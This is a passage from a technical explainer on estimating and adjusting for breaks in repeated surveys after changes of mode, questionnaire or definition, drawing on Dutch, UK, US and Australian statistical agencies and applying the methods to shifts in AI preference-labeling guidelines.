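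An analyst could instead assume that the 2021 break was the same size as the gap between web and face-to-face answers in a later round. The share with no religion rose 6.8 points, from 22.9% face to face in 2018 to 29.7% on the web in 2021. The gap between modes was 8.4 points in 2022 and 11.8 in 2024. Subtracting the 2022 gap would turn this rise into a fall of 1.6 points, and subtracting the 2024 gap would turn it into a fall of 5.0 points. Neither is a sound estimate, because the figures are unweighted and people partly chose their mode.

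The difference between 8.4 and 11.8 could be due to chance, but there are good reasons to think the 2021 gap differed from both. The 2021 survey had a much lower response rate, and people answered it during a pandemic, when many churches were closed. A temporary fall in religious practice that had ended by 2022 would not show up in a later experiment.

A developer who loses an old labeling interface without warning is in a slightly better position, because it can rebuild the interface later and have raters judge that month's stored answers with both versions. The developer still wouldn't know what the original raters would have chosen at the time, especially if the vendor had replaced most of them.

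### Closeness to the old series

According to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025), both sequences yield equivalent estimates. A later preprint, *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, found large differences between modes. It weighted web respondents and interviewed respondents (face-to-face or telephone) separately so that each group matched the full sample on demographics, then compared each group's answers to 143 opinion questions with the 2016–2018 results. The interviewed respondents' answers were closer to the earlier results on 70% of the questions, and the web respondents' answers were closer on 30%.

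These findings are compatible, since the sequences contain nearly the same mixture of modes. If web and interviewer-collected answers were interchangeable, each would be closer to the old results about half the time. The preprint therefore gives good reason to doubt that a web-only survey would continue the old series smoothly.

The differences persisted after the demographic adjustment, but this doesn't prove that they are measurement effects, since a selection effect could easily persist too. Schnabel's argument was about this kind of selective loss of respondents, because the weights don't include how religious people are.

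Nor does closeness to the old results show which mode is more accurate. Suppose the true share of people who pray daily falls from 50% in 2018 to 45% in 2022. People exaggerate to interviewers, which adds 6 points, and answer truthfully on the web:

| | True share | Face to face | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50% | 56% | – |
| 2022 | 45% | 51% | 45% |

The face-to-face figure for 2022 is 5 points from the old result. The web figure is 11 points away but exactly right. The face-to-face figure is closer because it has the same bias as the old series. If the web had instead made people understate how much they pray, the face-to-face figure would also be closer, but because it was more accurate.

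Real change can also make the wrong mode look closer to the old results. If the true share had risen by 6 points since 2018, to 56%, the accurate web figure would match the old face-to-face result. Anyone who took the match as proof of continuity would miss both the break in the series and the real increase.

A bias shared across years cancels out when those years are compared. If the only goal is to continue the old trend, that is a reason to keep some interviews under the old method, preferably with people assigned to it at random. Selecting the face-to-face respondents from a mixed survey is a poor substitute, and NORC doesn't recommend analyzing its data by a single mode.

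### Planned moves to the web

The European Social Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, also turned to the web during the pandemic, temporarily letting several countries invite people to answer online. It later made the approach permanent and plans to phase out face-to-face interviews across Europe by 2027. The gradual change leaves more time for mode experiments. But while countries use different methods, a gap between two of them may come from the methods instead of a difference in opinion, a problem the General Social Survey doesn't have.

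Countries that haven't switched to the web can help estimate the break in those that have. If trust in parliament falls by 4 points in a country that switches and by 1 point in one that doesn't, the estimated break is −3 points. This relies on the strong assumption that trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. A political scandal in one of them would bias the estimate, so a randomized comparison within each country is much safer.

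The University of Michigan's monthly Surveys of Consumers moved from telephone to web in stages in 2024. Unlike NORC in 2021, the university had collected web and telephone answers in parallel before the change, and it published a comparison for each variable. It found that the effects of the new method differed by question, so it advised users to be more cautious about month-to-month changes during the transition, which affected comparisons from March to July.

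A gradual switch spreads the break over several months:

false change this month = break × increase in the web share this month

If web answers to a question are 4 points more pessimistic than telephone answers, and the web share rises by 25 percentage points a month, the series will fall by 1 point a month for four months even when consumers' mood stays the same. A sudden switch would cause a single 4-point drop, which users would probably notice and question. The gradual decline is easier to mistake for real pessimism, but it gives the agency several months to compare the two modes and remove the break.

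## Estimating a break with a small parallel run or none

In 2005 the number of offences in the Dutch survey of crime victims jumped after a change of method. Statistics Netherlands had no parallel run, so it couldn't measure the break directly. Interviewers had previously visited people at home throughout the year. After the change, they telephoned everyone with a listed number, visited the rest, and worked only in the first quarter, with a new questionnaire.

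The agency did have results from 1997 to 2004. Its statisticians could use them to estimate what the old survey would have found in 2005, and treat the rest of the jump as the break. Van den Brakel and colleagues call this a "second best option" for agencies that can't run a parallel survey. Not estimating the break at all is worse. The US National Health Interview Survey changed in 1997 without a parallel run, and *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) reports that this made childhood asthma seem to have become less common.

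### The intervention model

Statistics Netherlands used an intervention model, a method that Harvey and Durbin had applied in 1986 to the effect of seat belt legislation on British road casualties. It splits each value of a series into four parts:

recorded value = trend + seasonal pattern + β × x + error

The trend is the slow movement of the series. In a common version, each month's level is the previous level plus a slope, and the slope itself changes a little at random:

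level this month = level last month + slope last month

slope this month = slope last month + random change

The trend is a straight line if the random changes are zero, and it bends more easily as they get larger. The seasonal pattern covers whatever repeats every year, so a series with one value a year doesn't need it. The error contains sampling error and any other irregular movement.

The remaining term represents the change of method. The dummy variable x is 0 under the old method and 1 under the new one, so its coefficient, β, is the estimated break. The model has no separate term for the old method's bias, which affects every value before the change and so becomes part of the trend. This makes β the difference between the two methods' biases, as in a parallel run.

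Suppose the share of raters preferring the cautious answer had risen steadily by half a point a month, reaching 54% in March. Extending that trend gives 54.5% for April. If the recorded share is 61%, the first estimate of the break is 6.5 points. With a parallel run, the developer in this example found a break of 5 points and a real increase of 2, so the trend-based estimate wrongly attributes 1.5 points of the real increase to the guideline.

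This first estimate depends entirely on the forecast, because some value of β will fit April's share perfectly. Van den Brakel and colleagues (2017) point out that a single value under the new method therefore adds nothing to the estimate of the trend. Later months do add information, because the same β has to fit all of them. If the share drops to 60% in May and stays there, the estimated break will shrink.

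### When the trend is wrong

The estimate depends on how the trend is modeled. Statisticians tested this for the UK's International Passenger Survey, which interviews travelers at airports, ports and the Channel Tunnel. They added an artificial break of 283,000 visits a month to old data and tried to estimate it. With the smooth trend described above, they estimated 295,000. With a trend whose level wanders at random, they estimated 444,000, and the standard error more than doubled, from 66,000 to 144,000.

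A standard statistical test had favored the wandering trend, but *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet based data collection* reports that the statisticians chose the smooth one because it came closer to the true break in nearly every series they tried. This seems sensible, though they knew the true break only because they had added it to the series themselves.

A good trend model still fails if something real happens at the moment of the change. Van den Brakel and colleagues give the example of a redesign that coincides with the start of the Global Financial Crisis. For a developer, the equivalent is releasing a new model in the same week as a new guideline, so that raters start judging different answers under different instructions. A dummy for the release would be 0 until March and 1 from April, exactly like the dummy for the guideline. The data then determine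 only the sum of the two effects:

estimated break = effect of the guideline + effect of the release

If the guideline adds 5 points and the release adds 3, the estimated guideline effect will settle near 8 points. Collecting more months of data makes this worse in one respect, because the standard error shrinks around the wrong number. Moving the release to June would make the two dummies differ in April and May, but the developer would then have only those two monthly values to separate the effects.

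Van den Brakel and Roels also describe dummies for breaks that aren't constant. If x takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on after the changeover, the break grows every month, which might suit a guideline that raters apply more strictly as they learn it. Another version lets the break vary by season. They warn that a more flexible term, though it may fit better than a constant break, absorbs real change more easily, especially when few values are available after the changeover.

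### Revisions and the value of waiting

Each new value changes the estimate, so an agency that publishes early has to revise. Van den Brakel and Roels studied a Dutch survey that moved from home visits to telephone interviews in 2005. With data up to 2006, they estimated that the new method had raised the share of people who always separate their chemical waste by 4.3 percentage points. One more year of data reduced this to 3.1. The standard error rose from 1.1 to 1.4, presumably because the extra value made the trend look less steady.

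A longer series improves the estimate of the break less when the slope of the trend changes over time. In a simulation, van den Brakel and Roels extended three series from 11 years to 44. The standard error of the break fell by about half for the series with a constant slope, but by only 13% and 17% for the two whose slope changed. Values from long before or after the break help to estimate a straight trend, but they provide little information about where a bending trend was in the month of the break.

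Sometimes the only way to estimate a break is to wait for more data collected after the change. Statistics Netherlands took over the fieldwork of the Dutch National Travel Survey in 2010, after its contract with a market research company ended over concerns about data quality. The conflict ruled out a parallel run, and the last two years of old data were unreliable, so the statisticians gave them less weight. Their final estimates of the breaks used data up to 2014. A developer that falls out with a labeling vendor could face the same problem, and would probably change its guideline again long before the estimate stabilized.

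### Tablets at the UK border

The International Passenger Survey switched from paper questionnaires to tablets between September 2017 and April 2018. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) thought that randomly assigning interviewers or shifts would disrupt the fieldwork too much. It trained one team at a time instead, and each site switched when its team was ready.

In the model, x therefore rose in steps, matching the share of visits that the tablets covered. For visits to the UK by overseas residents, it was 0.03 in September, 0.41 in December, 0.69 in February and 1 in April. The effect of a gradual rollout is easier to distinguish from a real event than that of a sudden switch, because a real event is unlikely to follow the same steps. But large sites make the steps uneven, and the statisticians attributed some of the imprecision to Heathrow's size.

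To find out in advance what size of break it could detect, ONS added artificial breaks to old data. The smallest break it could expect to detect in overseas visits was about 7% at the end of the rollout and 4.5% ten months later. For the number of overseas residents migrating to the UK, the figures were 37% and 28%. Early estimates were erratic. In two trials that differed only in the starting month, the estimates at the end of the rollout were 141,000 and 478,000 visits, when the true break was 283,000. Four months later, they were 314,000 and 291,000.

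The real estimates for overseas visits were more stable:

| Data up to | Estimated break in monthly visits | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | −244,000 | −397,000 to −91,000 |
| December 2018 | −212,000 | −319,000 to −105,000 |
| December 2019 | −234,000 | −340,000 to −128,000 |

ONS nevertheless decided not to adjust the series. The rollout took place while the UK was preparing to leave the European Union, which may have changed travelers' plans. A small pilot had also suggested that tablets would record higher spending, but almost all the first estimates, including those for spending, were negative. The statisticians thought Brexit and exchange rates might explain part of this.

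Their second reason is weaker. They had tested about eight distinct series and argued that no break would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. But the December 2018 estimate for overseas visits is almost four standard errors from zero, and the usual correction for eight tests requires only about 2.7. Something probably reduced the recorded visits, but the model couldn't show whether it was the tablets.

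A developer that introduces a guideline one team at a time could estimate the break better by keeping a separate series for each team, because the teams that haven't switched yet show what would have happened without the new guideline. The UK statisticians considered a model like this for airports, but they didn't have the separate series. They also doubted that airports as different as Heathrow and Bristol would be comparable, and a developer should have the same doubt about a team of doctors and a team of programmers.

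### Starting from a small parallel run

A parallel run that is too small to be useful alone can still improve the model. Statisticians usually fit these models with the Kalman filter, an algorithm that goes through the series one period at a time, predicts the next value, and corrects its estimates according to the error. Without a parallel run, they know nothing about the break, so they start β at zero with a very large variance. A parallel run gives them an estimate and a variance to start from instead.

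The effect is roughly that of averaging two estimates, each weighted by how precise it is. If r is the run's estimate, m is the model's, and their standard errors are s and t:

combined estimate = (r/s² + m/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

The Dutch Labour Force Survey shows how this works. In 2010 Statistics Netherlands moved many of the survey's first interviews from people's homes to the telephone. It ran both methods for six months, with 19,150 responding households under the old method and 16,906 under the new one. Van den Brakel and Krieg (2015), in *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities*, compared several estimates of the break in the number of unemployed people:

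| Method | Estimated break | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel run alone | 55,000 | 17,000 |
| Model alone | 36,000 | 12,000 |
| Model starting from the run's estimate | 43,000 | 10,000 |

The formula gives 42,000 with a standard error of 9,800, almost the same as the full model's results. The true standard error is probably somewhat larger, because the new-method interviews from the parallel run are also used in the model and so are counted twice.

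The model alone had a smaller standard error than a parallel run with 36,000 households, but its standard error, unlike the run's, depends on the model being right. Van den Brakel and Krieg found one way the model was wrong. It let the differences between first and later interviews drift over time, and this drift could absorb part of the break. When they held those differences constant, the model's estimate rose by about 7,000.

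For the official figures, Statistics Netherlands treated the parallel run's estimate of 55,000 as exact, despite its standard error of 17,000, rather than use the model's estimate or the combined one. This gave the smoothest transition, and the series continued to show a fall in unemployment that labor market experts saw no reason to doubt. The choice is understandable for an agency that has to publish every month, but it makes the series poor evidence on whether unemployment kept falling.

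The same weighting can mislead a developer that introduces a new guideline and a new model at the same time. Suppose the guideline adds 5 points and the model release adds 3. A small run in which both groups judge the new model's answers gives 5 points, because the release affects both groups equally, with a standard error of 3. The time series gives 8 points, because it includes both effects, with a standard error of 2. The combined estimate is 7.1, about 2 points too high. A developer that knows of such an overlap should use the run alone and accept the wider interval.

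### How much a small run saves

The Australian Bureau of Statistics looked for a cheaper way to measure the break in its Labour Force Survey than running two full-size surveys for 18 months. To detect a break of 2.5% in the number of unemployed people, it needed a standard error of no more than 0.9%. Van den Brakel and colleagues simulated 100 series and tried three smaller runs, each followed by the intervention model:

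| Size of the new sample | Length of the run | Standard error from the run alone | Time after the change until the error reaches 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the regular survey | 18 months | 2.79% | 18 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 1.98% | 12 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 1.38% | 9 months |
| No parallel run | – | – | Never (settles near 1.2%) |

Counting from the start of the run, the three options take 36, 24 and 27 months, so the 12-month run finishes first. It needs only a third as many extra interviews as a full-size run, but its final answer comes six months later than the full-size run's, with revisions along the way. The expected revision in the first year was about 4% for this option, compared with 5.8% for the smallest run and 2.7% for the largest.

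Without a parallel run, the standard error in van den Brakel and colleagues' simulation is 1.2%, which is still enough to detect a break of about 3.4%, compared with 2.5% with a run. But they generated the series from the same kind of model that they then fitted, so the trend was right by construction and no financial crisis or other surprise could coincide with the change. Protection against such surprises may be the main practical benefit of a small run, and the simulation doesn't measure it.

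### Using a related series

Another safeguard is a second series that follows the same real changes but is measured with the same method throughout. For unemployment, statisticians have used the number of people claiming benefits. If claims rise sharply in the month the survey changes, part of the jump in measured unemployment is probably real. The model can account for this by letting the random changes in the two trends be correlated.

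Van den Brakel and Krieg used the number of people registered at the Dutch employment office as the related series. The changes in slope of the two series had a correlation of 0.93, but adding the related series hardly affected the estimated break, which went from 36,000 to 33,000 with the same standard error of 12,000. Unemployment did not change dramatically that month, so the related series had little to correct.

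They decided against using it in the official figures. A new law on benefits can change how many people register without changing how many are unemployed. When van den Brakel and Krieg simulated such disturbances, the estimated correlation adjusted much too slowly, and in the meantime the register could pull the unemployment trend in the wrong direction.

For preference data, a second series could be labels from an AI judge, with its version and instructions fixed, on the same answer pairs that the raters see. If the judge's rate of choosing cautious answers also jumps in April, the new model's answers are a likely cause. The judge's labels wouldn't reflect a news story that changed what people want, but labels from a second project with an unchanged guideline could, provided its raters haven't read the new guideline.

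### Breaks in small groups

When the crime survey changed again in 2008, this time to start with web interviews, Statistics Netherlands decided that relying on a model alone was too risky. It paid for a parallel run in which about 19,000 people answered one version and about 6,500 the other. The 2017 paper by van den Brakel and colleagues has the smaller group answering the new version, while van den Brakel and Boonstra (2021), in *Estimation of domain discontinuities using Hierarchical Bayesian Fay-Herriot models*, have it answering the old one. The table follows the 2021 paper, with standard errors in brackets:

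| | National break | Average break in 25 police districts |
|---|---|---|
| Offences per 100 people | +9.7 (1.5) | +9.0 (7.7) |
| Share who sometimes feel unsafe | +4.6 points (0.7) | +4.5 points (3.6) |
| Share satisfied with the police | +4.8 points (1.6) | +5.0 points (8.2) |

The parallel run was large enough to estimate the break for the whole country, but in a typical district a break of 9 offences per 100 people was barely larger than its standard error. Splitting a sample into 25 equal parts multiplies the standard error of each part's estimate by 5, which is close to what happened here.

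Instead of assuming the same break everywhere, statisticians can "borrow strength", which means improving each group's estimate with data from the others. A simple version combines the group's own estimate with a prediction based on all the groups:

group's break = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × prediction

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + squared standard error of own estimate)

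Suppose one district's own estimate is 20 offences per 100 people, with a standard error of 7.7, and the prediction is 9. If true breaks vary between districts with a standard deviation of 4, w is 0.21 and the district's estimate becomes 11.3. Its standard error falls to about 3.5 if the prediction is precise.

Variables that predict the break are hard to find. Police records and demographics can predict how much crime a district has, but van den Brakel and Boonstra expected them to be much worse at predicting how far two questionnaires would disagree. Brakel, Buelens and Boonstra (2016), in *Small area estimation to quantify discontinuities in repeated sample surveys*, avoided this problem by predicting each district's result in the small survey, partly from its result in the large one, because a district with a lot of crime in one survey will usually have a lot in the other. They then estimated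 the break as the difference between the large survey's figure and the improved figure for the small one.

This made the district estimates more precise, but their uncertainty was hard to calculate because the large survey's figure appeared on both sides of the subtraction. One formula sometimes produced a negative variance, which is impossible. Van den Brakel and Boonstra therefore proposed modeling both surveys' results together and calculating the uncertainty of the difference from that single model.

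Borrowing strength is riskier when a guideline change targets one topic. Suppose a new medical passage causes a break of 25 points on medical prompts and none on 24 other topics. The average break is 1 point, and the standard deviation between topics is 5. If the medical estimate is also 25 points but has a standard error of 5, w is 0.5 and the formula pulls the estimate down to 13, about half the true break. The developer can prevent this by specifying in the model which topics the new passage covers, or by collecting enough medical labels to estimate that break on its own.

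## Joining the old and new series

A developer that has estimated a break still has to decide how to present the two series. In the March and April example, the share preferring the cautious answer rose from 54% under the old guideline to 61% under the new one, and the break accounted for 5 of the 7 points. The developer can backcast the series, which means restating past values at the level the new guideline would have given. It can instead restate the new data at the old level, or publish both figures as collected and report the break beside them:

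| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Backcast the past | 59% | 61% |
| Restate the new data | 54% | 56% |
| Publish the break only | 54% | 61%, of which 5 points are the break |

Backcasting suits a series that people will keep using for years. The developer adjusts the old figures once and can then publish new ones as they come in. But backcasting changes numbers that people have already quoted, and it requires an assumption about how raters would have used the new guideline before it existed.

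Restating the new data keeps the level that people are used to, which helps when a decision depends on that level. For example, a developer that only releases models scoring at least 55% on some measure presumably chose that threshold with the old guideline in mind. Statistics Netherlands restated its crime figures this way after the 2005 redesign because this was considered best for users, according to van den Brakel and colleagues (2017). The drawback is that every new figure has to be adjusted indefinitely, using an estimate of the break that keeps getting older.

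Publishing only the break is the safest option statistically, because it makes no claim about any period except the overlap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics came close to this in 1994, when it left its official history unrevised and Polivka and Miller offered adjustment factors to anyone who wanted them. Van den Brakel and colleagues object that this leaves users to build a consistent series themselves, although the agency knows the data best. Their objection seems right for a series with many users, because teams that each make their own adjustment will get different histories.

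A joined series is good enough for a chart, but it can't replace labels for training a reward model. Adjusting March's share from 54% to 59% doesn't show which of March's labels would have been different.

### Four adjustment formulas

Suppose that during the overlap 60% of raters prefer the cautious answer under the old guideline and 66% under the new one. Write O for the old share, N for the new share and y for a past value. The adjusted value is z:

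additive: z = y + (N − O)

ratio: z = y × N / O

variance-proportional: z = y + (N − O) × y(1 − y) / [O(1 − O)]

log-odds: ln[z / (1 − z)] = ln[y / (1 − y)] + ln[N / (1 − N)] − ln[O / (1 − O)]

All four methods turn 60% into 66%, but they give different results for other values. For a past value of 30%, the additive method adds the same 6 points, and the ratio method multiplies by 66/60, or 1.1. The variance-proportional method scales the 6 points by 0.21/0.24, because y(1 − y) is 0.21 at 30% and 0.24 at 60%. The log-odds method uses the odds, which are the share divided by one minus the share. The new guideline raised the odds from 1.5 to 1.94, a factor of 1.29, so the method multiplies the past odds of 0.43 by 1.29 and converts the result back into a share.

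| Method | Past value of 30% becomes | Past value of 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 36% | 101% |
| Ratio | 33% | 104.5% |
| Variance-proportional | 35.3% | 96.2% |
| Log-odds | 35.7% | 96.1% |

The additive and ratio methods give impossible shares for the past value of 95%, but the choice of method hardly matters when a series stays in a narrow range. Satisfaction with the police in the old Dutch policing survey ranged only from 62% to 68%, and over that range the additive and variance-proportional methods differ by at most about half a percentage point.

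Ratio adjustment is useful for counts because it can't make a positive number negative, but if it is applied separately to the two sides of a preference, the adjusted shares may not add up to 100%. If 30% preferred the cautious answer in the past, 70% preferred the other one. During the overlap, the share preferring the other answer fell from 40% to 34%, so the ratio method multiplies 70% by 0.85 and gets 59.5%. Adding the 33% for the cautious answer gives a total of 92.5%.

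Van den Brakel and colleagues proposed the variance-proportional formula in 2008 for the policing survey. It treats a share and its complement alike and usually keeps adjusted values within the possible range. But if the share was 5% under the old instrument and 15% under the new one, the formula turns a past value of 60% into 110.5%. The log-odds method gives 83%, which is possible but still adjusts the value by 23 points when the measured break was only 10. The 2017 paper warns that this kind of transformation can produce extremely large adjustments. It would be unwise to rely on any formula so far from the values seen in the overlap.

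For preference labels, the log-odds method has the advantage of matching the usual reward model formula, in which the log-odds of a choice equal the gap between the two answers' scores. In the example, the new guideline adds 0.26 to the gap in favor of caution. The log-odds adjustment is exactly right if every pair starts with the same gap and the guideline adds the same amount to each.

Real pairs, however, differ in how strongly raters favor caution. If raters had split evenly on every pair, adding 0.26 to each gap would raise a past share of 50% to 56%. If they had been unanimous for caution on half the pairs and unanimous against it on the rest, the share would barely move. A developer with several labels per pair could check which case is closer to the truth.

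When ties are allowed, three separately adjusted shares may not sum to 100%. Suppose the new guideline moves the cautious share from 50% to 56%, the other answer's share from 30% to 28%, and ties from 20% to 16%. The variance-proportional formula turns past shares of 30%, 40% and 30% into 35.0%, 37.7% and 24.8%, which sum to only 97.5%. Van den Brakel and colleagues (2008) spread such a discrepancy across the categories, making the largest corrections to the least precise figures.

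An adjusted value is also less certain than the original, because it includes the error in the break:

standard error of an additively adjusted value = √(s² + b²)

Here s is the standard error of the past value and b is the standard error of the break. With 2,000 labels a month and a break measured from 2,000 labels per arm, s is about 1.1 points and b about 1.5, so the adjusted value has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Every past month gets the same adjustment, so the error in the break cancels out when the developer compares two past months. It affects only comparisons between the old and new parts of the series.

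### Whether the break was always the same size

All these formulas take a break measured in one period and apply it to others. Van den Brakel and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the resulting series will "almost certainly" be biased, and that its standard errors don't include this bias. The assumption that the break also holds in other periods is more doubtful farther from the overlap, and it is very hard to check. The 2008 paper cites Soroka and colleagues, who recalculated a series exactly under a different classification and got substantially different results from those that linking gave.

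The gap between the old and new series at the changeover may be larger than in earlier years, partly because people tend to replace an instrument when it has stopped working well. European statistical offices changed their classification of industries because the economy had changed, so the old and new classifications probably disagreed more at the changeover than they would have ten years earlier. According to the 2017 paper, the Australian Bureau of Statistics has used exponential decay for long backcasts. For example, a 6-point adjustment might shrink to 3 points a year before the changeover and to 1.5 points a year before that.

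This kind of decay makes sense if the two instruments once agreed. For example, a new guideline passage about AI agents that spend a user's money would have changed few labels when chatbots could only write text. Decay makes less sense when the screen layout caused the break, because the layout could have affected raters just as much from the start.

A changing mix of prompts can also cause errors. In the earlier example, a 25-point break on medical prompts became a 5-point break overall because medical prompts made up 20% of the run. If they had made up 8% a year earlier, the overall break would have been 2 points, and a 5-point backcast would overstate that month's share by 3 points. The developer can avoid this error by adjusting each topic separately and then combining the topics in the proportions they had at the time.

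Developers can also test the assumption by randomly assigning today's raters to judge year-old answer pairs under the old or new guideline. If the break on those pairs is also about 5 points, changes in the prompts and models probably haven't affected the break much. However, last year's raters might have responded differently to the new guideline.

### Repeating the overlap

Measuring a break again later is another way to test whether it is constant. This was possible for the Dutch policing survey because the old and new versions ran together in both 2005 and 2006. Van den Brakel and colleagues used the 2005 break and the old survey's 2006 result to predict that 54.2% of people in the new survey would be satisfied with the police in 2006. The actual figure was 55.1%.

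The error of 0.95 points was well within its standard error of 1.9, but the test was weak. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the break only if the change was at least about 5 points, more than half the break itself. The same test in 25 police regions found one significant error, about as many as chance would produce. The regional standard errors were around 5 points, so the test could have missed large differences.

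Statistics Netherlands repeated the overlap more often after it redesigned its crime survey in 2008. According to the 2017 paper, the agency ran the designs in parallel again every year from 2009 to 2012, with about 6,000 people a year answering the earlier design and 19,000 the new one. This let the agency keep updating the link instead of relying on a single measurement.

The 2008 results give an idea of how small a change such a sequence can detect. That year, the break in the share of people who sometimes feel unsafe had a standard error of 0.7 points. If every later overlap were as precise, comparing any two years would reliably detect a change of about 2.8 points or more in the break. Fitting a straight line through all five years would detect a steady drift of about 0.6 points a year or more. For satisfaction with the police, where the standard error was 1.6 points, the drift would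 have to be at least about 1.4 points a year to be detected.

Even a long sequence of overlaps shows only how the break behaves after the changeover. This is direct evidence for restating new data at the old level, which assumes the break will stay the same in the future. It is weaker evidence for backcasting, because the break could have been changing before the changeover even if it was stable afterward.

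Shorter overlaps can also make a constant break appear to change. In the Dutch Labour Force Survey's parallel run of 2010, the monthly break in the number of unemployed people ranged from 1,000 in March to 110,000 in June. Van den Brakel and Krieg thought sampling error was the probable cause, and that low response to the new survey in May and June explained part of the rise at the end. The size of the variation supports their explanation, since the six monthly breaks had a standard deviation of about 36,000 and sampling error alone would give about 41,000.

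If repeated overlaps do show that the break moves around, the developer should widen its margins for older values. Suppose the break changes by a typical amount d in a random direction each quarter. The standard error of the adjustment k quarters before the overlap is then:

√(b² + k × d²)

With b and d both at 1 point, the standard error is 3 points for values from two years before the overlap.

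### How errors build up over several revisions

A developer that has revised its guideline five times needs five breaks to bring its oldest labels to the current level. If the errors in these links are independent, their variances add up:

standard error of the chain = √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃² + b₄² + b₅²)

Five links with a standard error of 1 point each give a total standard error of about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points either way, so an apparent 4-point rise in the preference for caution since the original guideline could come entirely from errors in the links. Collecting more labels in the current month wouldn't reduce those errors.

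More precise links would help, but they require many more labels. With shares near 55%, a link with a standard error of 1 point takes about 5,000 labels in each of its two arms, so five links take about 50,000. Reducing the standard error of the whole chain to 1 point would take five times as many labels per link, or about 250,000 in total. The total number of labels needed to keep the chain at the same precision rises with the square of the number of revisions.

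Errors that always go in the same direction build up faster. Suppose the developer always tests the new guideline with a special side team, whose extra care raises the share preferring caution by half a point. After five revisions, the chain will be off by 2.5 points, and the standard error won't reflect this.

If the developer has kept its original guideline and interface, it can avoid the chain by running them beside the current ones. This measures the whole difference in a single link with a standard error of 1 point. It requires raters who can apply the original guideline without being influenced by later versions, so new raters would probably be best. A direct comparison shows only the total difference, so the developer still needs the separate links to adjust data from the versions in between.

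Survey agencies face the same problem less often. The Dutch crime survey was redesigned in 2005, 2008, 2012 and 2021, and for the latest change Statistics Netherlands (CBS) ran the 2012–2019 design alongside its replacement. Connecting 2004 to 2021 therefore takes four links. A developer that revised its guideline every quarter would need four links to cover a single year, and would have only three months of data under each version, which is too little for a time-series model to estimate the breaks well.

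Van den Brakel and Krieg conclude that agencies should keep their methods unchanged for as long as possible. In their model of the Dutch labor force, the standard error of the trend rose each time another part of the survey switched to the new design. Developers can't follow this advice completely, because guidelines have to change as chatbots' abilities change. But developers can avoid revisions that only tidy the wording, since these may also cause a break and require another link.

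### Two redesigns and one change for users

Statistics Netherlands expected a second change when it redesigned its Labour Force Survey in 2010. Budget cuts would eventually force it to start with web interviews, but it had too little experience with them in household surveys. So it moved many first interviews to the telephone in 2010 and added web interviews in 2012, with another six-month parallel run.

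The 2010 redesign raised the estimated number of unemployed people by 55,000, and the 2012 redesign lowered it by 2,000. If the agency had backcast after each change, it would have raised its past figures by 55,000 and then lowered them by 2,000 two years later. Instead, it adjusted new data to the pre-2010 level until the end of 2012, then moved to the level of the final design and raised the earlier figures by the net 53,000. Van den Brakel (2022) notes in *Monthly Labour Force Figures during the 2021 Redesign* that the agency never published monthly figures at the intermediate level.

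In hindsight the delay made little difference, because hardly anyone would have noticed a second revision of 2,000. But the agency couldn't have known in 2010 that the second break would be so small. If it had been −40,000, users would have seen the past figures revised up and then most of the way back down.

The delay also meant that the official figures depended on the 2010 estimate for more than two years. The agency treated that estimate as exact, so the figures looked more precise than they were. In Van den Brakel and Krieg's model, the trend has a standard error of about 13,000 without the error in the break and about 16,000 with it.

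A third redesign in 2021 caused a much larger break. It added about 108,000 people to the unemployed, raising the total from roughly 300,000 to 400,000. The agency again published at the old level during the transition and switched in January 2022. NL Times' *Unemployment increased slightly in December* (2022) gave the rates under both methods:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 2.7% | 3.7% |
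| December 2021 | 2.8% | 3.8% |

Someone who compared November's old figure with December's new one would have seen a jump of 1.1 points, when the real increase was 0.1.

With such a large break, the choice of formula matters a lot. An increase from 300,000 to 400,000 can be treated as adding 100,000 or as multiplying by 4/3. For a past month with 500,000 unemployed people, the additive method gives 600,000 and the ratio method gives 667,000. The nine-month parallel run wasn't precise enough to show which method was better, because its monthly estimates of the break had standard errors of around 40,000.

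Comparing unemployment in 2009 and 2022 requires all three links, which add up to 161,000. The 2010 link had a standard error of 17,000 and the 2021 link one of 15,000. If the 2012 link was about as precise, their sum has a standard error of roughly 28,000. The direction of the 2012 break is unclear, since van den Brakel's 2022 paper describes it as small and positive, while the 2017 paper puts it at −2,000.

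A developer that planned to change its guideline in April and its interface in June could similarly restate its data at the old level, then backcast once after both changes. It would still need to measure both breaks. Combining the changes into a single revision would also remove a link, and replacing five separate revisions with one would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 1. However, raters would have to keep using a guideline with known faults in the meantime. That may be fine if the fault is a confusing example, but probably not if it is a passage that leads raters to reward dangerous medical advice.

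## When a new guideline asks a different question

Every adjustment so far has assumed that raters answer the same question under both guidelines and that only the bias differs. Suppose instead that the new guideline asks for a different judgment. The gap between the two arms of a parallel run is then:

new now − old now = [u(new question) − u(old question)] + [b(new) − b(old)]

The first bracket is a change of concept, meaning a change in what the developer is trying to measure, and the second is the change in bias. A parallel run measures only their sum, so a gap of 5 points looks the same whether the new guideline cleared up a misunderstanding or introduced a new standard. More labels won't separate the two, so the developer has to compare what labelers are asked to judge under each guideline.

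### Layoffs and discouraged workers

The 1994 redesign of the Current Population Survey included both kinds of change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts people as on layoff if they are waiting for an employer to call them back. By 1994, "layoff" commonly meant losing a job for good, so the old question picked up people who didn't fit the definition. BLS kept the definition and changed the questions. Interviewers now asked whether the employer had given a return date or any indication of a recall within six months.

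Cohany and colleagues report that this test removed nearly 60% of the people in the side sample who were first reported as on layoff. About half of those removed had been actively looking for work, so they could still count as unemployed. The new questionnaire also asked about layoffs more directly, which led more people to report one, so the 60% is not the old survey's error rate.

In 1994, BLS changed the definition of discouraged workers. These are people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they won't find one. A national commission had objected that the old definition relied on a subjective desire for work and on guesses about who was available. Under the new definition, a discouraged worker also had to be available for work and to have looked for a job within the past year, or since their last job if that ended within the year. Someone who gave up looking three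 years ago but would start a job tomorrow is discouraged under the old definition but not under the new one, however the questions are worded.

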